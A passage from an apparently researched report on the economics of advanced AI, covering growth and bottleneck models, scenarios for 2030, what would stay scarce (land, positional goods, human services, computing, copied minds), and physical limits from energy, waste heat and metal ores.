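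Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that a loop of this kind ran through most of human history. Larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, and growth slowly accelerated. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because an economy could turn extra output directly into more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and think most of them are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in it isn't warranted.

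*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

That simulation starts from full automation of software research, which has not happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the loop is now by looking for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in the number of human researchers or computer chips.

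Their test follows one trip around the loop. Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, so that the same performance takes half as much computing. On past trends, this raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, by about 4.5 points. If each point made AI research 15 per cent more productive, effective research effort would double, which on past trends would be enough to double efficiency again and keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. At that rate, research effort rises by only about half, so each trip around the loop achieves less than the last and the acceleration dies out.

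Both percentages are rough, because the 9 per cent comes largely from AI engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work, and AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even then, the rest of the economy might not speed up. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and much more slowly at the broader work that most businesses pay for. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which feed back into AI research and could accelerate alone, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output.

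### Tasks that machines cannot do

Both growth loops weaken if production still needs something that machines can't supply. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production as a large set of tasks and examines what happens when machines take over some of them.

How much more an economy could produce with advanced AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is above one, an economy can make up for a shortage of nursing by producing more software. If it is below one, people need some of both, and whatever is scarcest limits the total. At an elasticity of 0.5, tasks combine like the legs of a journey. If half of a two-hour trip becomes instantaneous, the trip still takes an hour, so a driver can make at most twice as many trips.

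In the same way, suppose every task starts out equally productive and machines then provide unlimited output in a share *s* of them. If output in the other tasks stays the same, the most that total output can grow to is:

maximum output = 1 ÷ (1 − s) times the starting level

Unlimited output in half of all tasks only doubles total output. Unlimited output in 90 per cent of tasks raises the total tenfold, and in 99 per cent a hundredfold, so the last few tasks matter far more than the first half. If software makes up 2 per cent of the economy, unlimited free software would make people only about 2 per cent richer.

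The formula holds output in the remaining tasks fixed, but displaced workers could move into those tasks. If machines took over 90 per cent of tasks and everyone moved, each remaining task would have ten times as many workers, which would raise the maximum another tenfold. The table shows the effect of this move and of a lower elasticity.

| Maximum output, as a multiple of the starting level | Unlimited output in 50% of tasks | In 90% | In 99% |
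|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5, nobody changes jobs | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Elasticity 0.5, everyone moves to the remaining tasks | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Elasticity 0.2, nobody changes jobs | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Elasticity 0.2, everyone moves | 2.4 | 18 | 316 |

Much physical work could employ more people. Former accountants could retrain as electricians or care workers, though slowly and not all of them. Extra workers would not remove other bottlenecks. A drug trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years whoever runs it. If the law requires a human doctor to sign every prescription, prescribing remains a human task even when a machine does it better. An economy with excellent software would stay towards the left of the table if it had no capable robots, or if they were legally barred from hospitals and building sites.

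AI research has bottlenecks too. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same formula to an AI system that depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can help to improve. In their model, progress comes in a spurt and then stalls until AI starts to help with the other kind.

### Why bottlenecks might make the gains slow

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tested the bottleneck idea against American history. They found that within a task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. They argue that automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

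Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth, with machines gradually taking over both production and research. In the simulation, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but very slowly. According to the version of their abstract in Marginal Revolution's post of the same title (2026), output would be only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060. They call the simulation "inherently speculative" and marked the March version of the paper as preliminary.

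In the model, machines take over about 2 per cent of tasks a year, and the elasticity is only 0.2. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes the slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity. But it objects that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck, and that general-purpose robots could remove that bottleneck much faster than past automation did.

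The objection is correct if machines can do every task, because all the inputs can then grow together, as in the 15 per cent model, and no task falls behind. It is weaker if machines can do almost every task, because at an elasticity of 0.2 the last 1 per cent of tasks can still limit output to about three times its starting level. The 2 per cent pace is easier to challenge, because it comes from a history of machines that each did one job, while advanced AI, by definition, could do nearly all of them.

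If weak links delay the benefits of AI, the dangers may come first. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that when production depends on every link in a chain, breaking one link does great damage. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could attack the financial system long before AI had automated enough other work to make people much richer.

### Three scenarios for 2030

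Jones and Korinek have both worked on much longer horizons, but their September 2026 paper with three co-authors stops at 2030. The AI company Anthropic published it through its Anthropic Institute. Korinek and colleagues use their scenarios to show which outcomes follow from which assumptions. They say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

The model divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, employ 62 per cent of them, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, keeps the same tasks. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Each scenario then sets five things:

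- the share of all tasks that AI can affect
- how often people actually use AI for those tasks
- how much more productive each use is
- how much of the use replaces a worker and how much helps one
- how many new tasks for people appear as machines take over old ones

In the "substantial" scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks by 2030, and people use it for 40 per cent of the work in those tasks, so it is used in 12 per cent of all work. AI raises productivity in that work by 57 per cent, or 0.45 on the model's logarithmic scale. Since labour earns 60 per cent of income, the gain in overall productivity is roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3 per cent. GDP rises by more, because firms also build 14 per cent more capital to run the automated work.

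| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

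The labour share falls because the whole wage for an automated task goes to the owner of the machine, however little the firm saves by switching. Unemployment rises because a software engineer needs time to become an electrician, and displaced workers find it especially hard to change occupations in the extreme scenario. In all three scenarios, average wages are higher than they would be without AI, but this result depends on how quickly investors can add capital. When Korinek and colleagues made capital harder to expand, the average wage in the extreme scenario was 9 per cent lower than without AI, even though GDP was 21 per cent higher.

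The 15.4 per cent growth in the extreme scenario has a different cause from the 15 per cent in the machine-only model. It comes from AI spreading quickly through office work and could not continue indefinitely on office work alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker would level off at about seven times the level without AI, even if AI provided unlimited output in every cognitive task, every displaced worker moved to another job, and investors added all the capital the economy could use. Going further would require robots. The model leaves them out, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

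The model also leaves out most of the feedback between AI and research. AI raises research spending only by making the economy larger, and research cannot make AI better. By 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent higher in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say these effects are probably a lower bound. Their model ignores business cycles, financial crises and catastrophic risks, any of which could make the real outcome worse than the one shown in the table.

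They say current data can't rule out any of the three scenarios, which hardly differ before the end of 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI capabilities, use and productivity are rising (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

### Acemoglu's estimate two years on

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year. He used the same kind of multiplication, estimating that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under 5 per cent of work, and that AI would cut labour costs there by about 27 per cent. He concluded that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.71 per cent over the decade. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this with other scenarios from Korinek,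 in which GDP grows by as much as 18 per cent a year.

Acemoglu's estimate now looks like the low end of the range. In the modest scenario, AI raises productivity by 0.7 per cent by 2030, four years before the end of the decade his estimate covers. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work within them, or 1.4 per cent of all work. After two years, that is close to a third of the share Acemoglu projected for the full decade, though the two measures are not identical.

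His estimate may still prove roughly right for the kind of AI that existed when he made it. It is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can do nearly all work, because he was not trying to model that.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The gap between these results seems to come more from what each model assumes than from who built it, since the same economists helped produce very different ones. Korinek helped write both the paper in which AI barely speeds up research before 2030 and the one with a singularity in six years. Jones helped write both the forecast of 4 per cent more output by 2040 and the scenario with 32 per cent more by 2030.

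The most important assumption is how much work machines eventually do. Acemoglu assumes about a twentieth of it, the extreme scenario assumes just under a third by 2030, and the models of explosive growth assume nearly all of it, at least in research. Only the last resembles advanced AI as this report defines it. With an elasticity of 0.5, even the bottleneck formula gives a hundredfold increase in output once machines do 99 per cent of tasks. Much of the dispute between the two camps is therefore about how soon machines could do that much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divide to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

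The elasticity matters almost as much, and economists know little about it. The value of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below one to above one, and if the elasticity is above one, there is no ceiling. The elasticity could also change as AI transforms the economy. For example, if a hospital could replace some nursing with better drugs and monitoring, nursing would limit output less.

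The remaining disagreement is about research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, while Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Both can be right, because the first result is about a future in which AI does all software research and the second is about the present.

Together, the models offer reasonable support for the claim that advanced AI could multiply output many times over, provided its machines are cheap and can do physical work. Their support for any particular date is much weaker.

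### Why fast growth is not the same as post-scarcity

Very fast GDP growth would not by itself end scarcity in the weak sense, but it would shorten the wait. The sixfold rise in income needed for a one-morning working week would take about ninety years at 2 per cent growth and about thirteen at 15 per cent. By the bottleneck formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, a sixfold increase in output requires unlimited output in about 83 per cent of tasks if nobody changes jobs, or about 59 per cent if everyone moves to the remaining tasks.

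But that calculation assumes that the household's income grows as fast as GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher than without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged because labour's share falls by about a quarter. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that a much smaller share need not mean less money for workers overall. Still, a household that lives on wages would be no closer to working one morning a week unless it owned capital or received some of the gains in another way.

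Fast growth can also leave people with less to consume for a time. If owners in the machine-only model reinvested 80 per cent of output instead of 40 per cent, growth would rise to 35 per cent a year, but at first people would have only a third as much to consume. An economy rapidly building data centres and robot factories could grow at a record rate while most people's lives hardly changed.

How much a household gains also depends on what it buys. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek warns that computers, robots and human labour may become relatively cheaper while energy, food and housing become more expensive. A family that spends half its income on food and rent would spend everything it earns on them if their prices doubled while its income stayed the same, even if every other good became free.

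GDP can also understate progress because it counts goods at the prices people pay. It excludes most unpaid work at home, so it would not reflect most of the time a family saved by having a robot cook and clean. A good that becomes almost free, as artificial light did, also nearly disappears from GDP. An economy could therefore come close to weak post-scarcity with a modest GDP, or have an enormous GDP and still fall short of it.

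No growth rate is high enough to end scarcity in the strong sense. A price above zero means that a buyer still gives up something to get the good, so a large GDP partly reflects choices people still have to make. The bottleneck formula supports the same conclusion, because the contested lakefront is an input that machines cannot increase.

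## Price theory: what would remain scarce when most goods are cheap

Growth models usually combine all goods into a single output, so they can't show some goods becoming almost free while others become more expensive. Economists study these changes with price theory, which explains what goods cost relative to one another. If machines make most goods cheaply, people may have more left to spend on things machines can't make more of, such as land in a good location, and bid up their prices. Whether this happens depends on how much more people buy of the goods that become cheap.

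### Cheap goods can still use a lot of resources

A price is the cost of one more unit, but the resources a good uses depend on the price multiplied by the quantity. If the price of a robot-made meal halves and people order twice as many, they spend as much on meals as before, and the meals use as much of the economy's labour, energy and equipment. This kind of rebound in demand is why British households used more energy for lighting even as lamps became far more efficient.

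Lower prices raise demand only a little for some goods and a lot for others. People can eat only so much, so cheaper food freed most farm workers for other jobs. The economist Alex Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. In Britain two centuries ago, by contrast, people found so many new uses for cheap coal that they spent more on it in total. Nobody knows which pattern AI-made goods would follow. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economist Philip Trammell hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Imas complains that economists have almost no data on how strongly demand responds to price.

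### When cheap goods make land dearer

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a simple model to show why this matters for rents. The model economy has 100 units of resources a year and 10 plots of land. People buy automated goods and split the rest of their spending equally between land and everything else.

If automated goods take 60 units of resources, 40 are left to produce other goods. Land uses none of these resources because it already exists. Since people spend as much on land as on those other goods, total rent is also 40, or 4 per plot.

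Land gets 40, rather than half of the remaining 40, because rent is also income that landowners spend. Total income is therefore 140 (100 from resources and 40 from rent), which matches the spending of 60 on automated goods, 40 on land and 40 on everything else.

Now suppose automated goods become so cheap that people spend only 20 on them. That leaves 80 for everything else, so total rent rises to 80, or 8 per plot. If people instead buy so many more automated goods that they still spend 60, rent stays at 4. In general:

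total rent = (land's share ÷ everything else's share) × (total resources − spending on automated goods)

The two shares are the fixed proportions in which people divide the money they don't spend on automated goods. Rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls, which a lower price doesn't guarantee. According to Song, whether spending falls depends on how quickly people tire of extra units. If someone with twice as many automated goods values the next one less than half as much, spending falls and rent rises. If they value it more than half as much, the opposite happens.

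The paper is an unreviewed preprint. Song reports using AI tools extensively, including for the algebra, and says that people still had to check the proofs. The rent result is easy to check, though, because it follows from adding up income and spending as above. It is correct under the model's assumptions, but these are restrictive. The supply of land never changes, competition forces firms to pass on every saving, and the proportions stay fixed however rich people become.

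Higher rent doesn't necessarily hurt tenants either. Suppose a household has 10 units of income and no land. When it spends 6 on automated goods, it has 2 for land, which rents half a plot, and 2 for everything else. When it spends only 2 on automated goods, it has 4 for land, which still rents half a plot because rent has doubled, and 4 for everything else. But if machines also replace its work and its income falls to 6 while the economy's total stays at 100, it has only 2 for land and can rent just a quarter of a plot. The household is then worse off because its income fell, so it matters who owns the scarce assets.

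### Land and location

The historical evidence on land fits the first half of Song's example. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017) tracked house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870. After inflation, prices hardly changed until the mid-twentieth century and then rose steeply. Higher land prices explained about 80 per cent of the rise after the Second World War, while building a house did not become much more expensive. The study doesn't show that cheaper manufactured goods caused this, since planning rules and easier mortgages also pushed land prices up.

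Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch, gives reasons to doubt that land will absorb more and more income. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he points out that people have repeatedly found substitutes for goods in fixed supply once those became expensive enough, as when farmers learned to grow far more food on each hectare. His discussion with Imas also raises the possibility that much of a house's value today comes from being close to other people, and that this may matter less when people no longer produce most goods. A flat near an office district would lose value if the offices emptied, but people would still value living near their grandchildren.

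Neither point applies well to land that people want for itself. Trammell lists natural beaches among the goods that could stay scarce indefinitely, along with historical artefacts and fast routes for private travel, such as restricted road lanes.

### Positional goods and contests

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's demand for what he called positional goods. Some, such as old master paintings, are physically limited. Others are limited because they depend on rank, such as a place among the top tenth of graduates, or because crowding spoils them, such as a cottage in a quiet valley once everyone can afford one there. Hirsch compared competition for these goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. As ordinary goods become cheaper, people spend more of their income competing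 for positional ones.

Imas and Kristóf Madarász found evidence that people value exclusion itself. In their experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy rather than one of many, and 21 per cent more for an AI-made one. Bids for a print in a laboratory are weak evidence of how people would spend a large income over a lifetime, but the results suggest that people would still want exclusive things once everyone was comfortable.

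One reply is that people can compete in many different ways. A town can have a best baker, a best chess player and a best gardener, and each may care little about the other two contests. Adding contests creates more winners and so eases positional scarcity, but doesn't end it, because not everyone can win the same contest.

Some contests also consume real resources. Trammell's examples include weapons, hacking and cyber defence, legal services and advertising. People value these partly for having more of them than their opponents. If AI makes legal work ten times cheaper and both sides of a lawsuit buy ten times as much, they spend as much as before and neither is more likely to win. Trammell thinks legal spending might eventually level off, because beyond some point the outcome depends on the evidence. Military spending might not level off if the larger force almost always wins. A country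 could therefore use much of its new abundance to keep up with a rival.

### Services valued because a person provides them

Human time is limited in much the same way as land. Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art. A doctor's job would count even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, as long as patients would pay extra for a human to do those two things.

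He expects spending to shift towards this sector as automated goods become cheap. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes more than 75 per cent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then services to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He adds that Starbucks tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

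This evidence does not show how much people would pay for a human to provide a service once a machine was equally good. Services in such data include banking and phone contracts, which few people buy for human contact. Rich parents may hire tutors because they want a human teacher, or because no machine could yet prepare their child for an exam as well. Imas acknowledges the gap and says researchers would have to ask people what they would pay to have a person do each task.

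Concert attendance is similarly limited as evidence. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) reports that a record 159 million people attended Live Nation shows in 2025 and links this to the falling cost of machine-made output. But a company's attendance also rises when it expands abroad, and most of Live Nation's fans that year came from outside the United States for the first time.

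Trammell shows with a formula how even a mild taste for human services could come to dominate spending:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ), where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, *L* is the quantity of human services per person, and *e* is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can then provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human services only 1. With one unit of each, people spend about 9 per cent of their budget on human services. If human services stay at one unit, that share rises to 52 per cent with five units of machine-made goods and 99 per cent with ten. The share rises because people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, while an hour with a good teacher is worth as much as before.

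Trammell nevertheless thinks this outcome is unlikely, mainly because the formula leaves out new goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that people can use only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, and who might predict that their descendants would spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Intelligent machines could invent new goods faster than people ever have.

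He also argues that human services take customers' time as well as their money. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may choose to spend an evening on it instead of going to a play, even when the ticket is free. Candelon and colleagues make a related point, citing the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

Imas replies that Trammell is describing a distant limit, while his own question is where people in rich countries will spend and work as AI makes commodities cheap. He sees the decline of craft work as one stage in a longer process. Most families chose machine-made shirts, he argues, because they could not afford handmade ones. He also notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. A commenter on his essay objects to his use of today's billionaires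 as a guide, since they can buy only goods that exist today, just as a rich medieval household could not have bought air travel.

Trammell's argument about new goods seems stronger for the long run, because Imas's evidence comes mostly from comparing rich and poor households at one time. But they disagree about what share of its income a society will spend on human services. If people still want to hear a particular singer, her evenings remain scarce even when concerts are a tiny part of GDP.

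### Computing capacity

Computing capacity differs from land because people can make more of it. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to research by Charles Jones cited in the discussion. Until recently, the price of computing, like that of food, fell faster than people found new uses for it. That may have changed. One of the speakers says that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because better AI models have made each hour of computing more valuable.

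A temporary shortage of chips and power could explain that price too. For the scarcity to last, demand has to keep exceeding supply. Song compares two cases. In the first, the number of chips and the demand for output are both fixed, and better technology lets each chip produce more, so the rent on chips falls almost to zero. In the second, computing sets a hard limit on output and people want more than that limit allows, so buyers bid against one another and the rent persists however cheap the other inputs become.

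New uses make the second case more likely. Oil was once just a lamp fuel, but people found ways to use it in cars, jet engines and plastics, so its share of GDP rose even as production grew a thousandfold. Trammell expects intelligent machines to be more versatile than any earlier product. But high rents give companies a reason to build more chips and data centres, so lasting scarcity would have to come from something they can't expand fast enough, most likely energy.

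### If minds could be copied

All these cases assume a roughly fixed number of people. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), and Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considered what would happen if that number were not fixed. Suppose engineers could run a human-like mind on a computer and copy it as easily as a file. If a copy can earn $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, its owner, or the mind itself, gains by making another. Each new copy competes for the same work and pushes the wage down a little. Copying remains profitable until the wage is close to $1, which just covers electricity and hardware.

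Thomas Malthus described the same trap for human populations in 1798. People in rich countries escaped it because output grew faster than population and families later chose to have fewer children. It would be much harder for output to outgrow a population of digital copies, which could double as fast as someone could buy the computers, while a human generation takes decades. The average mind might still be poor even if the total economy were enormous.

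The argument needs several conditions:

- Copies must be cheap, and employers must regard them as good substitutes for one another.
- Nobody must effectively limit copying. A few groups that keep copying are enough, because their descendants soon outnumber everyone else.
- The copies must have little income apart from wages.
- The copies must have interests that matter. Otherwise they are just cheap machines, and cheap machines are what abundance requires.

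If only the last condition fails, low wages are still a problem for humans. Feeding and housing a person costs far more than running a program, so people could not live on a wage that covered only a program's running costs. They would need income from property or transfers.

Governments could most easily intervene on the second condition, by licensing copying or by requiring anyone who makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on. Bostrom doubted that this would work without global coordination, since any country that allowed free copying would gain workers faster than the rest. Hanson, by contrast, thinks that minds on subsistence wages could still live pleasantly, because virtual food, houses and scenery cost almost nothing to provide. Such minds might have many of the comforts in the weak definition of post-scarcity, but they would have to work most of the time to afford them, and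 the definition also requires that people work very little.

Imas and Trammell discuss a related selection argument, which holds that owners who save nearly everything and never have enough will eventually hold most of the wealth, even if they are rare at first. Imas answers that few people want wealth for its own sake, and that tycoons have spent theirs on things like libraries. Trammell thinks longer lives could weaken this restraint. He adds that people might also create more minds out of generosity, since someone who believes every additional happy being makes the world better would always have a use for more computers.

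No one knows how to copy a human mind, and researchers disagree about whether any AI system has interests of its own. Still, the economic logic is sound if the conditions hold, and a society could meet them through a series of minor business decisions rather than one obvious mistake.

### What defeats each sense of post-scarcity

Positional goods alone rule out post-scarcity in the strong sense. Advanced AI could build artificial lakes or convincing virtual ones, and many of the forty families might be just as happy with those, but any two that still wanted the original shore would have to compete for it. The Mises Institute's *The End of Scarcity* makes a more general argument, close to Robbins's, that even a civilisation that captured all the energy of its star would have to divide it between projects. That is right as long as wants keep growing with power, but it doesn't count against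 post-scarcity in the weak sense.

Housing is the necessity most vulnerable to a shortage of land, but the world has enough land to house everyone. Even at the projected peak population of 10.3 billion, giving every four people a plot of 1,000 square metres would take less than 2 per cent of the Earth's land. Land could prevent an end to scarcity in the weak sense only where people need a particular location, for instance to get their children into a decent school, or where rules prevent building.

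The need for human services could prevent an end to material scarcity only if the standard for ending it includes a great deal of personal attention. If everyone wanted three hours of one-to-one human help a week and half the population could provide it, each provider would work six hours a week. Round-the-clock human care for one patient takes more than four full-time workers, so people who needed constant care would have to accept machines for most of it, or others would have to work much longer.

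Expensive computing would make it harder to end scarcity in the weak sense if the machines that grew food or treated patients needed the same chips that richer buyers wanted for other uses. Military contests could have a similar effect by using up resources that would otherwise supply necessities. Both problems depend on who can pay and what governments decide. Unlimited copying of minds is the most serious threat because the population would grow to absorb any increase in production.

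Neither advanced AI nor anything else could end scarcity in the strong sense, so the claim that AI is necessary to end it is only trivially true in that sense. The case for AI as the way out of scarcity has to rest on the weak sense, which price theory does not rule out.

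## Physical estimates: energy, materials and the speed of building

Even if weak post-scarcity would satisfy everyone, producing the goods would take energy, materials and time. These requirements limit how much advanced AI could produce and how soon. Some of the limits are firm because they follow from well-measured quantities, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Estimates of how fast robots could build more robots are much less certain.

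### What is left when labour is cheap

In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, Pueyo traces food back through its supply chain to show that all goods come from four scarce inputs: land, raw materials, energy and human work. Crops need fertiliser, which contains nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Nitrogen is free from the air, but turning it into fertiliser takes energy, while phosphorus and potassium come from mines. Making the trucks that carry the harvest also takes ore, energy and work. If machines do the work cheaply, land, raw materials and energy become the limits.

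Pueyo expects intelligence to remove those limits too. Fusion would make energy almost free, cheap energy would let people turn common elements into rare ones, and indoor farms and new planets would supply land. The weakest step is turning one element into another. Nuclear reactions can do this, but they involve roughly a million times more energy per atom than chemical ones, so mining poorer ore would nearly always be cheaper. People on Earth also couldn't use unlimited energy, even if it were free, because of the heat it would produce.

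### Enough energy for ten billion people

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts per person. The average American uses nearly 10 kilowatts. If ten billion people each used 10 kilowatts, the total would be 100 terawatts, about five times present use. (The decent-living minimum for everyone is only about 5 terawatts.)

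About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses NASA's estimate that the planet reflects 30 per cent of it, which leaves roughly 120,000 terawatts that the Earth absorbs. If ten billion people each used as much energy as the average American, they would use less than 0.1 per cent of the absorbed amount.

Collecting 100 terawatts of solar power would take a lot of land, but not an impossible amount. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has written a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* assumes that a sunny site gets 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and that panels turn a fifth of it into usable electricity. On those figures, 100 terawatts would take 2.5 million square kilometres of panels, an area slightly smaller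 than Argentina and about a twentieth of the land people now farm. This probably overstates the energy needed, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines that burn fuel.

Solar energy grew by 30 per cent in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Panels supplied roughly 0.3 terawatts on average that year, so at the same growth rate they would reach 100 terawatts in about 22 years. The panel technology already exists, but growth that fast would be hard to sustain for so long, and solar power on that scale would also need storage and transmission lines.

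### Where the heat goes

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning coal or running a fusion reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. The Earth can shed this extra heat only by radiating it into space, so the surface warms until the outgoing radiation matches the absorbed sunlight plus the added heat.

A useful threshold is 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or 1,200 terawatts. That is about 2.4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Under the central estimate of how strongly the climate responds, that much extra heat would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2°C, on top of any greenhouse warming.

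The threshold is sixty times present energy use. If energy use grows at a constant rate and none of the energy comes from sunlight, the time left is:

years = ln(60) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| Growth in energy use per year | Years until 1,200 terawatts |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (the 2025 rate) | about 240 |
| 3% | about 140 |
| 15% | about 29 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | about 6 |

The economy can grow faster than its energy use, which would delay the point at which it reaches the threshold. According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, world energy use has risen sixfold and the economy fourteenfold since the 1950s. If both keep growing at the same relative rates, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would reach the threshold in about 200 years rather than 140.

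*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* sets a much higher limit, the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C. A simple radiation balance puts that at more than 400,000 terawatts. This limit is a poor guide to safe energy use, since crops would fail long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that energy use growing by about 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from fuels or from starlight.

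Solar panels on the ground avoid most of this problem at moderate scales, because they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But they can add heat when they are darker than the ground they cover. If desert sand reflects 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent, then with 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand would. That is more than the 40 watts of electricity it delivers.

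Waste heat would not prevent weak post-scarcity. Even if all 100 terawatts came from fusion, the extra heat would be only 0.2 watts per square metre. But waste heat does rule out endless growth in energy use on Earth, however cheap the energy becomes.

### Metals, fertiliser and scrap

People mine the best ore first, so each tonne of metal tends to take more work than the last. This matters most for copper. Binder reports in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that the average copper ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent today. Halving the percentage doubles the rock that miners have to dig up and crush for each tonne of copper.

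He estimates that once the economy had grown fivefold, new ore would contain about 0.25 per cent copper, and mining a tonne of copper would take twice as much equipment as it does now. In an economy ten times today's size, new ore would contain about 0.15 per cent. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming their own mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract them rises by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000.

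Manufacturers would switch to other metals before then. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable carrying the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs half as much. Iron is plentiful too. Binder expects poorer metal ores to slow growth only slightly, because mining is such a small part of the economy.

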